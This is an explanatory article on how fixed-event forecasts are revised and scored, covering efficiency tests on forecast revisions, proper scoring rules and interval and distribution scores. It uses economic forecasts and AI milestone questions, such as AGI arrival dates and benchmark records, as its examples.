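# Revising and scoring forecasts of dated AI milestones

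## What is a fixed-event forecast, and how can an AI milestone be posed as one?

A fixed-event forecast is one of a series of forecasts, made at different times, of the same outcome. They are common in economics. For example, a finance ministry may predict this year's growth in January, and again in April and July. Because all three forecasts are of the same year's growth, a reader can judge whether the ministry revised them sensibly as well as whether it ended up right. Economists have tests for how well such revisions use information, and scores for the forecasts themselves. People now forecast artificial intelligence in a similar way, posting a probability or a date for some milestone and updating it as news comes in. Whether the same tests and scores work for these forecasts depends largely on how the question is worded.

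### One outcome, several forecasts

Every quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the US central bank, surveys a few dozen professional forecasters and publishes their median answers. In late 2024 the median forecast for 2025 growth in US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) was 2.2 percent. It had risen to 2.4 percent by February, according to *Forecasters See Brighter Outlook for Growth and Employment in 2025* (Philadelphia Fed, 2025). It then fell to 1.4 percent, before rising to 1.7 percent in the *Third Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Philadelphia Fed, 2025) and 1.9 percent in the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Philadelphia Fed, 2025). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) later put actual growth at 2.1 percent, after lowering its previous estimate by 0.1 percentage points.

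| Survey | Forecast of 2025 growth (%) | Revision | Error, with the outcome at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 2.2 | – | −0.1 |
| First quarter 2025 | 2.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 1.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 1.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 1.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The oldest forecast came closest, which is probably luck, and a fair warning against judging anybody on a single series.

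Let Y be the outcome, D the target date and fₙ the n-th forecast of Y. The *horizon* is the time between making a forecast and D. A *revision* is the new forecast minus the previous one, rₙ = fₙ − fₙ₋₁, and the *revision path* is the whole sequence from the first forecast to the last. The error of the n-th forecast is eₙ = Y − fₙ.

Two identities follow, and Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, build their tests on them. First, any forecast equals the initial forecast plus all the revisions since. Second, if the published outcome counts as the last entry in the series, the current forecast's error equals the sum of all the revisions still to come. In February 2025 the panel's forecast was 2.4. The remaining revisions were −1.0, +0.3, +0.2 and a last +0.2 from the final forecast to the outcome, which add up to the February error of −0.3.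 So a forecaster whose future revisions are predictable also has a predictable error. Weak efficiency, the property that past revisions do not predict later revisions or the final error, is based on this link.

A *fixed-horizon forecast*, which Bakhshi and colleagues call a "rolling-event" forecast, always looks the same distance ahead, so its target date moves with the calendar. In their example, the polling firm Gallup asked people each month what inflation would be in twelve months. In their example of a fixed-event forecast, the bank Merrill Lynch asked fund managers each month about one particular date, starting two years before it and ending one month before it. This typically gave 23 forecasts of the same number.

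Fixed-event and fixed-horizon forecasts are easy to confuse because one table can hold both. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel expected growth of 2.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.7 percent in the previous survey. That increase of 0.4 points is a revision. The panel's forecast for the following quarter also rose between the two surveys, from 1.6 to 2.1 percent, but that increase is not a revision because the first number is for the first quarter of 2026 and the second is for the second quarter. Fixed-horizon data like Gallup's contain no revisions, so nobody can use them to check whether revisions are predictable.

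The path for 2026 growth is longer and still open. From late 2024 onward the medians were 2.1, 2.2, 1.6, 1.6, 1.8, 2.5, 2.2 and, in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 2.1, back where they began seven surveys earlier. In the spring 2025 survey, the median fell by a point for 2025 and by 0.6 points for 2026. Because the same survey moved both paths, two revision paths that overlap in time provide less evidence than two separate ones.

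### Three ways to ask about a milestone

A *value question* asks what a quantity will be on a fixed date. For example, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a question on the highest score anyone will achieve before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles for AI systems. In late October 2026 the forecast was 96.5, with a range from 94.4 to 98.3.

A *deadline question* asks whether something will happen by a fixed date. For example, Metaculus asked whether the AI company OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing its model GPT-5, that the model was AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what human minds can). The answer was no. A deadline question can be answered "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can't be answered "no" until the deadline. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a new Moon landing before 2030.

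An *arrival-date question* asks when something will first happen. The forecaster gives a date or, better, a distribution over dates. In late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, a lesser milestone, the forecast was 3 September 2027, and the range began on 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of these predictions may have been old, since predictions on the site stand until their owners change them. Or some forecasters may have thought that the system already existed but that nobody had ruled on it yet.

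An arrival-date distribution gives the probability that a milestone arrives by any given deadline. Let T be the unknown arrival date, and let F(t) = P(T ≤ t) be the probability that the milestone arrives on or before date t. The probability of arrival by the end of 2028 is F(31 December 2028), the probability of arrival by the end of 2035 is F(31 December 2035), and the probability of arrival between those dates is the difference. If the range for general AI marks the middle half of the probability, then F is 0.25 in late March 2028, 0.5 on 8 November 2030 and 0.75 in October 2036.

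F cannot fall as t grows. A forecaster who gives 40 percent for arrival by 2030 and 35 percent for arrival by 2032 has made a mistake, whatever happens. But F need not reach 1, because the milestone may never arrive. Metaculus uses the wording "when (if ever)" in a question about a crash programme toward AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects. If a forecaster gives "never" any probability above zero, the average arrival date is infinite, and if that probability is more than half, there is no median date either.

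Converting deadline probabilities back into a distribution over dates is harder, because each probability fixes F at only one point. Two people can both give a 50 percent chance that the milestone happens by 2030, even though one expects it within a year of that date and the other thinks it will happen either next year or not this century.

A threshold turns a question about a value into a question about a deadline. For example, "What will the best ARC-AGI-2 score be at the end of 2026?" becomes "Will the best score be at least 96.5 at the end of 2026?" A median forecast of 96.5 implies about an even chance. Economists can do the same with the Philadelphia panel's survey, which assigns probabilities to 11 ranges for each year's growth. Adding up the probabilities for the ranges from 1.5 percent upward gives the probability of growth of at least 1.5 percent. Clements (2003), in *Evaluating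 the Survey of Professional Forecasters probability distributions of expected inflation*, derived event probabilities of this kind from the panel's inflation distributions and tested them for efficiency.

The conversion is simpler for benchmarks because the usual question concerns the best score so far, which cannot fall. Let M(t) be the record at date t and T(c) the date on which it first reaches c. Then M(D) ≥ c exactly when T(c) ≤ D. For example, a record of at least 97 on 31 December is the same event as the record first reaching 97 by 31 December. A forecaster who gives a distribution for the record at each of several dates therefore also gives a point on F at each of those dates, for every threshold. This doesn't work for unemployment, which can fall. If it reaches 5 percent in June and is back at 4 by December, the answer to "reaches 5 by December" is yes, but the answer to "at least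 5 in December" is no.

A threshold discards information about how far the result was from it. If the threshold is 97, final records of 96.9 and 60 both count as "no", although a forecast of 96.5 would have been nearly right in the first case and far off in the second.

Economists typically use fixed-event forecasts for value questions, such as how much the economy will grow in 2025. The date is known in advance, the forecast horizon shortens as it approaches, and a statistical office then publishes the figure. The record score on an AI benchmark as of 31 December can be forecast in the same way. A deadline question is similar because its date is also fixed, but the outcome is either 1 or 0 and the forecast is a probability.

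The arrival-date question fits the definition of a fixed-event forecast, because T is a single unknown fact and forecasters can revise their estimates of it for years. It differs from the other questions in that its horizon is unknown. The horizon is the time left until D, and here D is the date being forecast, so a forecast made today might be two years from the event or thirty. The series also has no scheduled last entry.

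The phrase "target year" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean a date set in advance, as when the Philadelphia panel raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 1.9 to 2.2 percent, or the quantity being forecast, as when someone moves their year for AGI from 2032 to 2030. Both forecasters would say they had revised a forecast for a target year, but a test designed for the first kind of revision would give misleading results for the second. It is best to use "target date" only for a date set in advance, and "arrival date" for a date being predicted.

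### Points, intervals and densities

Forecasts differ in how much of the probability distribution they report. A *point forecast* is a single number, an *interval forecast* is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome, and a *density forecast* is the whole distribution. These distinctions don't matter for a yes-or-no question, because a single probability gives the whole distribution. For an arrival date, the whole distribution is F.

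A point forecast given without an interval leaves out more uncertainty when the horizon is longer. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who announces in mid-September that the economy will grow by 2.1 percent this year and 1.7 percent next year. Judging by past errors in German forecasts, a plausible 80 percent interval runs from 1.75 to 2.45 for this year, but from −0.3 to 3.7 for next year. The second interval is more than five times as wide and includes a recession, yet a news report would present the two numbers in the same way. Krüger and Plett based these widths on 1,307 past forecasts with known outcomes, from 1991 to 2022, and no AI milestone has a comparable record.

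The median of a panel's answers also differs from the median of one person's distribution. Forty economists can all answer 2.4 even if each is very unsure.

### Scores that reward honest answers

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. The obvious rule for a yes-or-no question rewards forecasters for exaggerating. It awards the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so someone who said 80 percent gets 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Metaculus illustrates the problem with the roll of a die. The true chance of rolling a six is about 17 percent, and a forecaster who reports 17 percent will average 0.72 under this rule, while one who reports 5 percent without believing it will average 0.80.

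A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Two such rules cover most forecasts of yes-or-no questions.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, (p − o)², where o is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes a milestone has an 80 percent chance of arriving by the deadline. Reporting 80 percent scores 0.04 if it arrives and 0.64 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 90 or 70 percent instead gives an expected score of 0.17. If the belief is q and the report is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero when forecasters report what they believe. Some authors use Brier's original version, which adds the squared gaps for "yes"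 and "no" and is therefore twice as large.

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. Raising a forecast from 99 to 99.9 percent improves the score from −0.01 to −0.001 if the answer is yes, but worsens it from −4.6 to −6.9 if the answer is no. In the second case, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecaster who puts 0 percent on an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so the choice between the two rules matters most for people who are nearly certain.

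For a value or an arrival date, the log score is the natural logarithm of the forecaster's probability density at the outcome. A forecast spread evenly over ten benchmark points has a density of 0.1 and scores −2.3 if the result lands in that range. One spread evenly over half a point has a density of 2 and scores +0.7 if the result lands in that narrower range. Metaculus adds a small constant to every density to prevent extreme scores.

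A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts only on average. If a question resolves "yes", a reckless forecast of 99 percent scores better than an honest one of 80 percent, so Metaculus advises against reading much into individual scores. A given AI milestone arrives only once, so scores can't be averaged over repeated outcomes as they can for economists' forecasts of yearly growth.

Forecasts of AI milestones face three further difficulties. First, the expected arrival date moves later as time passes without the event (the *waiting effect*), so some revisions are predictable even when the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Second, the milestone is seldom clearly observable, and people may disagree for months about whether or when it happened. Third, the pace of AI progress changes, so forecast errors from one period may be a poor guide to errors in the next.

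## How should forecasts of one outcome change as information arrives, and do they?

If each forecast of an outcome uses everything the forecaster knows, earlier revisions should not help predict the next one. Many published forecasts don't meet this standard, especially averages over many forecasters. But predictable revisions don't always mean that someone reasoned badly.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

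Suppose each forecast is the expected value of the outcome, given everything the forecaster knows at the time. In symbols, fₙ = E[Y | Iₙ], where Iₙ is the information available for the n-th forecast. Suppose also that the forecaster forgets nothing, so Iₙ includes everything in Iₙ₋₁.

A forecaster who expects to raise the forecast next month should raise it now. Today's expectation is already the best guess of next month's expectation, or E[fₙ | Iₙ₋₁] = fₙ₋₁. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. The expected revision, rₙ = fₙ − fₙ₋₁, is therefore zero, whatever has happened so far. The forecaster already knows the earlier revisions, so they can't predict the new one. For any earlier revision rₘ, the average of rₘ × rₙ is zero, so the two are uncorrelated.

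The variance of a sum of uncorrelated numbers is the sum of their variances. The first forecast's error is the sum of all later revisions, plus whatever error remains in the last forecast f_N. That remaining error is also unpredictable from the revisions, so

Var(e₁) = Var(r₂) + Var(r₃) + … + Var(r_N) + Var(e_N).

The revisions thus account for all the uncertainty in the first forecast except what is left at the end. The expected squared error cannot rise as the date nears, because each revision lowers it by the revision's variance and a month without news leaves it unchanged.

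If a benchmark's record at the end of the year will be 80 plus four quarterly surprises, each equally likely to be +2 or −2, the January forecast should be 80. Each surprise has a variance of 4, so the forecast's expected squared error is 16 in January and then 12, 8, 4 and 0 as the quarters pass. After two good quarters the forecast should be 84, and the next quarter is no more likely to be good than bad.

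An efficient forecast therefore follows a jagged path, which Bakhshi and colleagues call "spiky" and contrast with one that moves smoothly toward the outcome. Anyone who noticed the trend in a smooth path could have predicted where the forecast was going, even though such a path may look more professional.

All of this concerns averages over many outcomes. The Philadelphia panel's error for 2025 growth rose from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points over two revisions, which is compatible with efficiency. A series of forecasts whose errors all have the same sign is also compatible with efficiency, because a single shock shortly before the target date can leave every earlier forecast too high.

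The result also depends on the forecast being an expected value. Revisions to a median can be predictable even if the forecaster is perfectly rational. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a benchmark record will stay at 80 and a 40 percent chance that a new model will raise it to 100. The expected value is 88 and the median is 80. Once the new model's results are out, both forecasts become either 80 or 100. The expected value falls by 8 with probability 0.6 and rises by 12 with probability 0.4, so its average revision is zero. The median either stays at 80 or rises by 20, so its average revision is +8.

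### Two regressions and a forecaster who moves halfway

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this reasoning into a test of weak efficiency. The efficiency is "weak" because the test uses only the forecaster's own past forecasts, so someone could pass while ignoring other relevant information, such as the price of oil.

One version of the test regresses each revision on the previous one:

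rₙ = α + β rₙ₋₁ + uₙ.

The other regresses the forecast's final error on the revisions made so far:

eₙ = α + β₁ rₙ + β₂ rₙ₋₁ + uₙ.

The term uₙ is the part the regression leaves unexplained. Under weak efficiency, every β is zero, and α is also zero unless the forecasts are biased.

The first regression has two practical advantages. It can be run without the outcome, which helps when a statistical office keeps changing its figures. It also avoids the problem of overlapping errors. The error of the third forecast is r₄ + r₅ + r₆ and so on, and the error of the fourth is r₅ + r₆ and so on. They share every term except r₄, so they are correlated even for a perfect forecaster, and an analyst who treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

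Suppose news raises the correct forecast from 60 to 68 and nothing else happens. A forecaster who fails by moving only halfway to the correct forecast each month will report 64, 66, 67 and 67.5. The revisions are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, each half the one before.

Fresh news each month hides the pattern without removing it. Let xₙ be the correct forecast, so that the forecaster reports fₙ = ½fₙ₋₁ + ½xₙ. Subtracting the same equation for the previous month gives

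rₙ = ½rₙ₋₁ + ½(xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

The last term is half of the latest news, which nobody could have predicted, so the slope β is 0.5. If the news is about equally variable from month to month, the autocorrelation of the revisions (the correlation between each revision and the one before) also settles at 0.5. In general, a forecaster who moves a fraction g of the way has a slope of 1 − g.

This forecaster's errors are also predictable. Each revision moves the forecast only halfway to where it should be, so the expected error equals the latest revision. A reader could improve the forecast by adding that revision again. After the move from 60 to 64, for example, the reader would forecast 68.

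The formula also applies to forecasters who revise too much. Someone who moves one and a half times the required distance reports 72, 66, 69 and 67.5, with revisions of +12, −6, +3 and −1.5. The slope is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5.

### What economists found

*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 to fixed-event forecasts (which it called "fixed horizon") by four major forecasters and their consensus. The forecasters absorbed news slowly, and they seemed to avoid large, rapid changes that might make them look inconsistent.

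Nordhaus's 1987 paper extended the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, the revisions were positively correlated. If the forecasts had been efficient, roughly half of the correlations should have been negative. The tests were probably not independent, since one oil shock can affect many forecasts, but the imbalance is still large.

A single revision path seldom contains enough data for a reliable test. With 20 pairs of consecutive revisions, the standard error of the correlation is about 1/√20, or 0.22, so a forecaster with a true autocorrelation of 0.4 would pass a test for zero correlation more often than not. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) addressed this by pooling several events in one regression. For forecasts by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, the slopes had the opposite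 sign from those Nordhaus found. They averaged −0.41 for growth and −0.23 for inflation, so the institute tended to reverse part of each revision in the next one.

Pooled events that overlap in time share some of their news, and allowing for this changed the result in a study by Bakhshi and colleagues. They pooled monthly forecasts of seven events, UK inflation in each December from 1994 to 2000. Each forecast was an average over around 70 fund managers. The slopes on the previous two revisions were only −0.06 and −0.13. Bakhshi and colleagues then tested whether the slopes and the average revision could all be zero. With conventional standard errors, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the forecasts were efficient) was 0.01 or less. It rose to 0.17 after they allowed for news shared between events.

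Bakhshi and colleagues' second regression, which let each year have its own average error, was less favorable, because past revisions did help predict the errors. They put more weight on the first regression because its overlap problem is simpler. They found that the fund managers had predicted too much inflation in six of the seven years, by nearly half a percentage point on average across all seven. Britain had left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992, and people still learning how inflation behaved under the new policy could have made such errors without being irrational.

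The average absolute error fell by about 0.03 percentage points each month, as one would expect. But with only seven outcomes at each horizon, the formal tests could not establish that the variance of the errors had fallen.

### Testing all the horizons together

Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derived tests that use all forecast horizons at once. The simplest checks whether the mean squared error rises as the date nears, which it should not. Another checks whether long-range forecasts vary more from year to year than short-range ones, which would be a bad sign. A forecaster who knows little about a distant year should stay close to the long-run average, and forecasts for different years should spread out as information arrives.

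A third test checks whether the variance of a revision is less than twice its covariance with the outcome, which must be true for the revision to lower the expected squared error. Random noise in the forecasts raises the variance of revisions but not their covariance with the outcome, so a noisy forecaster can fail the test. In simulations with samples of 100 outcomes and equal noise at every horizon, this test detected the noise about 70 to 99 percent of the time, while the better-known check on squared errors seldom did.

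Patton and Timmermann also proposed a single regression of the outcome on the earliest forecast and every later revision:

Y = α + β₁ f₁ + β₂ r₂ + … + β_N r_N + u.

For an efficient forecaster, α is zero and every slope β is one. A slope of 1.5 on the March revision, for example, would suggest that the forecaster changed the forecast too little in March.

Patton and Timmermann applied the tests to the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's internal forecasts, using 79 quarters between 1981 and 2000 and horizons from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. Conventional tests often detected no inefficiency, but when Patton and Timmermann combined them with the new tests, they rejected efficiency for output growth and both measures of inflation. Long-range forecasts of the GDP deflator, one of the inflation measures, varied more than short-range ones.

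Most of their tests have a version that replaces the outcome with the last forecast. If the forecaster is efficient, the last forecast is an unbiased stand-in for the outcome, given what was known when the earlier forecasts were made. This could be useful for an AI milestone whose outcome people dispute. But it tests only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another, so a well-behaved series of forecasts for an imaginary economy would pass even if someone submitted it as a forecast of the real one.

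Another advantage of comparing several forecasts of the same outcome is that the rule about squared errors holds even if some years are much harder to predict than others. This is because each year's early forecasts are compared only with later forecasts for the same year.

### Individuals and averages

*Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) collected published slopes from regressions of forecast revisions on previous revisions. The last two rows of the table come from *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014), which analyzed 188,639 individual growth forecasts from 36 countries.

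| Forecast | Source of the forecasts | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| UK growth | One institute | −0.41 |
| UK inflation | One institute | −0.23 |
| US corn production | One government department | 0.40 |
| US soybean production | One government department | 0.21 |
| Growth, G7 countries | Individual forecasters | 0.09 |
| Inflation, G7 countries | Individual forecasters | −0.04 |
| Growth, 12 industrial countries | Averages of forecasters | 0.31 |
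| Inflation, 12 industrial countries | Averages of forecasters | 0.16 |
| Growth, 18 industrial countries | Averages of forecasters | 0.33 |
| Growth, 36 countries | Individual forecasters | 0.20 |
| Growth, 36 countries | Averages of forecasters | 0.40 |

These slopes are not strictly comparable. For example, Dovern and colleagues measured revisions over three months, and their figures in the table are for forecasts made close to the end of the year. Franses and colleagues warn that many studies used biased standard errors and so probably rejected efficiency too often. Still, the slopes are all positive for average forecasts, while the results for individuals and single institutions are mixed.

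More recent data on individuals also show little correlation between consecutive revisions. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) used monthly forecasts of annual US inflation from 2010 to 2019, with about 100 forecasters a year. The correlation was −0.04, or −0.11 excluding months when a forecaster made no change. Forecasters revised only 43 percent of the time, and they revised less often toward the end of the year even though new inflation figures came out every month.

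Other studies disagree about whether individuals overreact or underreact to news. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that individual forecasters typically overreact while the consensus underreacts. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, Fuhrer found significant underreaction among individuals in two surveys of professionals and one of consumers.

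Part of the difficulty may be that a single slope can't describe both small and large revisions. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) reports an S-shaped relationship between past revisions and later errors in forecasts of companies' sales. The relationship reverses direction when revisions are large. A forecaster could therefore mishandle both ordinary news and big surprises and still have an average slope near zero.

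### What a failed test means

The usual interpretation of a positive slope is that the forecaster smooths, spreading a change of mind over several revisions. One understandable reason to do this is that a forecaster who jumps from 2 percent to 4 and back to 2 may lose clients, even if each number was the best available at the time.

The published number may therefore differ from what the forecaster believes. Baley and Turén built a model in which forecasters update their beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule but face a penalty for inaccuracy, a penalty that depends on their distance from the consensus, and a fixed penalty for any revision. They keep a published forecast until changing it is worth the fixed penalty. The simulated forecasts failed efficiency tests in much the same way as the real ones. So a failed test is evidence against using the published forecasts as they stand, but it doesn't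 establish that the forecasters misunderstood the news.

A negative slope is usually interpreted as overreaction, but erratic judgement can also produce one. Franses and colleagues treat a forecast as a statistical model's output plus an adjustment based on intuition. Suppose the model is efficient and the expert adds a new, unrelated adjustment each month. An adjustment of +1 in March disappears in April, so it raises March's revision by 1 and lowers April's by 1. If σ² is the variance of the month's news and v is the variance of the adjustments, the slope is −v / (σ² + 2v). It is about −0.33 when the two variances are equal and approaches −0.5 as v grows relative to σ².

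The slope moves toward zero if the adjustments persist. If the forecaster uses no model and the correlation between one month's adjustment and the next is ρ, the slope is −(1 − ρ)/2. A forecaster whose intuition follows a random walk would have a slope of zero and pass the test, even though the forecasts contained no information about the economy.

In this framework, a positive slope usually requires the expert to discount current news and give extra weight to last month's. Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing fixed-event forecast revisions*, the published version of the work, conclude that a non-zero correlation can't be read directly as either smoothing or overreaction. Separating the explanations would require estimating what the model alone would have predicted and subtracting that from the forecast to get the expert's adjustment.

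Forecasts made without human judgement can also be noisy. Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Forking-Sequences*, studied neural networks that repeatedly forecast the same future values. Averaging each new forecast with earlier forecasts for the same date reduced the volatility of the revisions by a median of about 10 to 13 percent, while accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that some of the original movement was probably noise, and that a little smoothing is sensible for forecasters like these.

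The forecaster may also care more about errors in one direction. Clements considered this case together with uncertainty that changes over time. Suppose a planner would rather overestimate next year's benchmark scores than be caught unprepared, and so reports the 75th percentile of their distribution. If the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 6 points, the report will be about 4 points above the expected score. When the standard deviation has fallen to 3, the report will be only about 2 points above it, so the forecast will have fallen by 2 points without any bad news. If uncertainty falls quickly in some periods and slowly in others, the revisions can also be correlated.

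This explanation is easy to invoke after a failed test, and hard to refute unless the forecaster stated their aims beforehand. It is better to ask forecasters explicitly for the expected value. Patton and Timmermann show that their results hold for any penalty under which the expected value is the best report. Squared error is one such penalty, and some others treat high and low errors differently.

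### Why a crowd can be slow when its members are not

An average forecast can adjust too slowly even if each forecaster updates efficiently. Suppose everyone initially expects a benchmark score of 60, and the true result will be 72. Each person then receives a private clue equal to the true result plus some random error. If the clues are as uncertain as the initial forecast, the best response is to move halfway from 60 to one's own clue. Someone whose clue is 80 will forecast 70, and someone whose clue is 64 will forecast 62.

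In a large crowd the random errors cancel, so the average clue is 72, but the average forecast is 66 because caution pulls everyone toward 60. After a second clue of the same quality, each person gives the initial forecast of 60 a weight of one third, and the average rises to 68. After a third clue it rises to 69. The crowd's revisions of +6, +2 and +1 are all in the same direction, even though each member has used their own clues perfectly. Anyone who could see all the clues would have forecast 72 at the start.

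The same problem affects tests that use the outcome. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that regressing outcomes on consensus forecasts can give a slope other than one even when the individual forecasters use their information efficiently but each has only part of it.

The international data fit this account fairly well. Dovern and colleagues found a higher slope for the average forecast than for individuals in 29 of 31 countries. They also checked whether averages were slow because many forecasters failed to update. They found that 80 to 90 percent changed their forecast at least once in three months, whereas the slope for average forecasts, about 0.5 without allowing for differences between horizons, would imply that only half updated in a given quarter.

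But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the individual slope of 0.20 was also well above zero. Members of a panel can also often see the consensus, and an efficient member who saw the average move from 60 to 66 would treat that as information about everyone else's clues and revise further. Baley and Turén took their data from the Bloomberg terminal, where forecasters can see the consensus in real time. The forecasters' errors were still related to how far they had been from the consensus, so they apparently gave it too little weight.

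Forecasts can take months to reflect new information. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) found that errors in the average forecasts from three surveys took between six months and a year to shrink by half after economic shocks. Adding more forecasters would not necessarily help, since members of a panel also share errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports significant correlation among forecast errors in the Philadelphia Fed's survey.

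Crowd medians for AI milestones can be slow to change for the same reason, and also because they may include both this week's predictions and last year's. Suppose that 100 people have forecasts spread evenly between 45 and 55, and that news should raise every forecast by 20 points. If 40 people update in the first month, 20 more in the second and the rest in the third, and when they update is unrelated to their original forecasts, the crowd median changes as follows.

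| | Before the news | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have updated | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Crowd mean | 50 | 58 | 62 | 70 |
| Crowd median | 50 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 70 |

The median barely moves in the first month, because most people have not yet updated their forecasts. It jumps in the second month, when those who have updated become the majority. An observer might think something important happened in the second month, although all the news came before the first. The mean's path is more useful here, but a few extreme forecasts can distort it.

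To learn whether the members of a crowd use information well, one should therefore test each person's revisions separately. If only crowd figures are available, it helps if they cover the same people at both dates, since a change in membership can move the median without anyone changing their mind. Baley and Turén kept only forecasters who had made a prediction in all 12 months of a year, though people who answer every month may not be typical.

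Why the crowd is slow matters less to someone who only wants the best forecast. If the crowd's revisions reliably continue in the same direction, it makes sense to move further in that direction than the published number. How far depends on the slope, which economists estimate from many past events. A handful of AI milestones would give only a rough estimate, and *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that even professional economists' error patterns change over time.

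## How are ranges and full probability distributions for a fixed date evaluated?

A forecaster can revise a point forecast sensibly every month and still be far too sure of it. Efficiency tests don't detect this overconfidence because they use only the central number. Judging the forecaster's confidence requires a range or a full distribution, which should be as narrow as the forecaster's knowledge justifies.

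### Coverage, width and the interval score

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast ranges. For 80 percent intervals, it should be about 80 percent. But a forecaster asked about ten benchmarks could reach that figure by giving a range of 0 to 100 for eight of them and ranges sure to miss for the other two. Coverage is also noisy when there are few outcomes. Even if a forecaster's 80 percent intervals are exactly right and the outcomes are independent, there is an 11 percent chance that all ten outcomes will fall inside and a 12 percent chance that six or fewer will.

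The *interval score* combines coverage with width. For an 80 percent interval from l to u, it is

(u − l) + 10 × (the distance from the outcome to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower scores are better. The multiplier depends on the stated probability. For a κ percent interval it is 200/(100 − κ), which gives 4 for a 50 percent interval and 20 for a 90 percent one.

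This multiplier makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster slightly lowers the bottom of an 80 percent interval. The width always grows by the amount of the change, while the penalty shrinks by ten times that amount if the outcome falls below the interval. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome below the interval is 10 percent. The same is true at the top, so the best interval leaves a 10 percent chance on each side.

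Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent intervals for a benchmark's year-end record, first in January and again in October. The scores depend on the final record as follows.

| Final record | January interval, 60 to 84 | October interval, 76 to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 | 6 |
| 83 | 24 | 16 |
| 86 | 44 | 46 |

If the record ends at 83, the October interval misses by only one point and still gets the better score because it is much narrower. If the record ends at 86, the October interval scores worse because the penalty for the larger miss outweighs the advantage of being narrower.

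Coverage can also look right overall while the intervals are wrong in a predictable way. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2023) examined a standard model's forecasts of how large stock-market losses could become over the next one to ten trading days. The model tended to underestimate the risk in calm periods and overestimate it in turbulent ones. These errors can cancel out in a single coverage figure, so the paper tested whether the forecast percentiles were right whether the forecast losses were large or small, instead of only on average.

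### Judging a whole distribution

The *probability integral transform* (PIT) is the probability that a forecast gave to results at or below the actual outcome. If F is the forecast distribution and y is the outcome, the PIT is F(y). For example, if the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation 4, an outcome of 84 has a PIT of 0.84.

If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall below the forecasts' 10th percentiles, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. The PIT values should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near both ends suggest that the distributions were too narrow, and too many in the middle suggest that they were too wide. If most values are near 1, the forecasts were too low.

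This check is harder to interpret for fixed-event forecasts. If a new model pushes a benchmark record up sharply in December, the January, April and July forecasts may all have PIT values near 1 because of that one surprise. The check is also a poor measure of how informative the forecasts were, since someone who gives the same historical distribution every year can have perfectly even PIT values.

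The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) measures calibration and informativeness together:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared gap is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will the result be at most x?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the outcome, such as benchmark points. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

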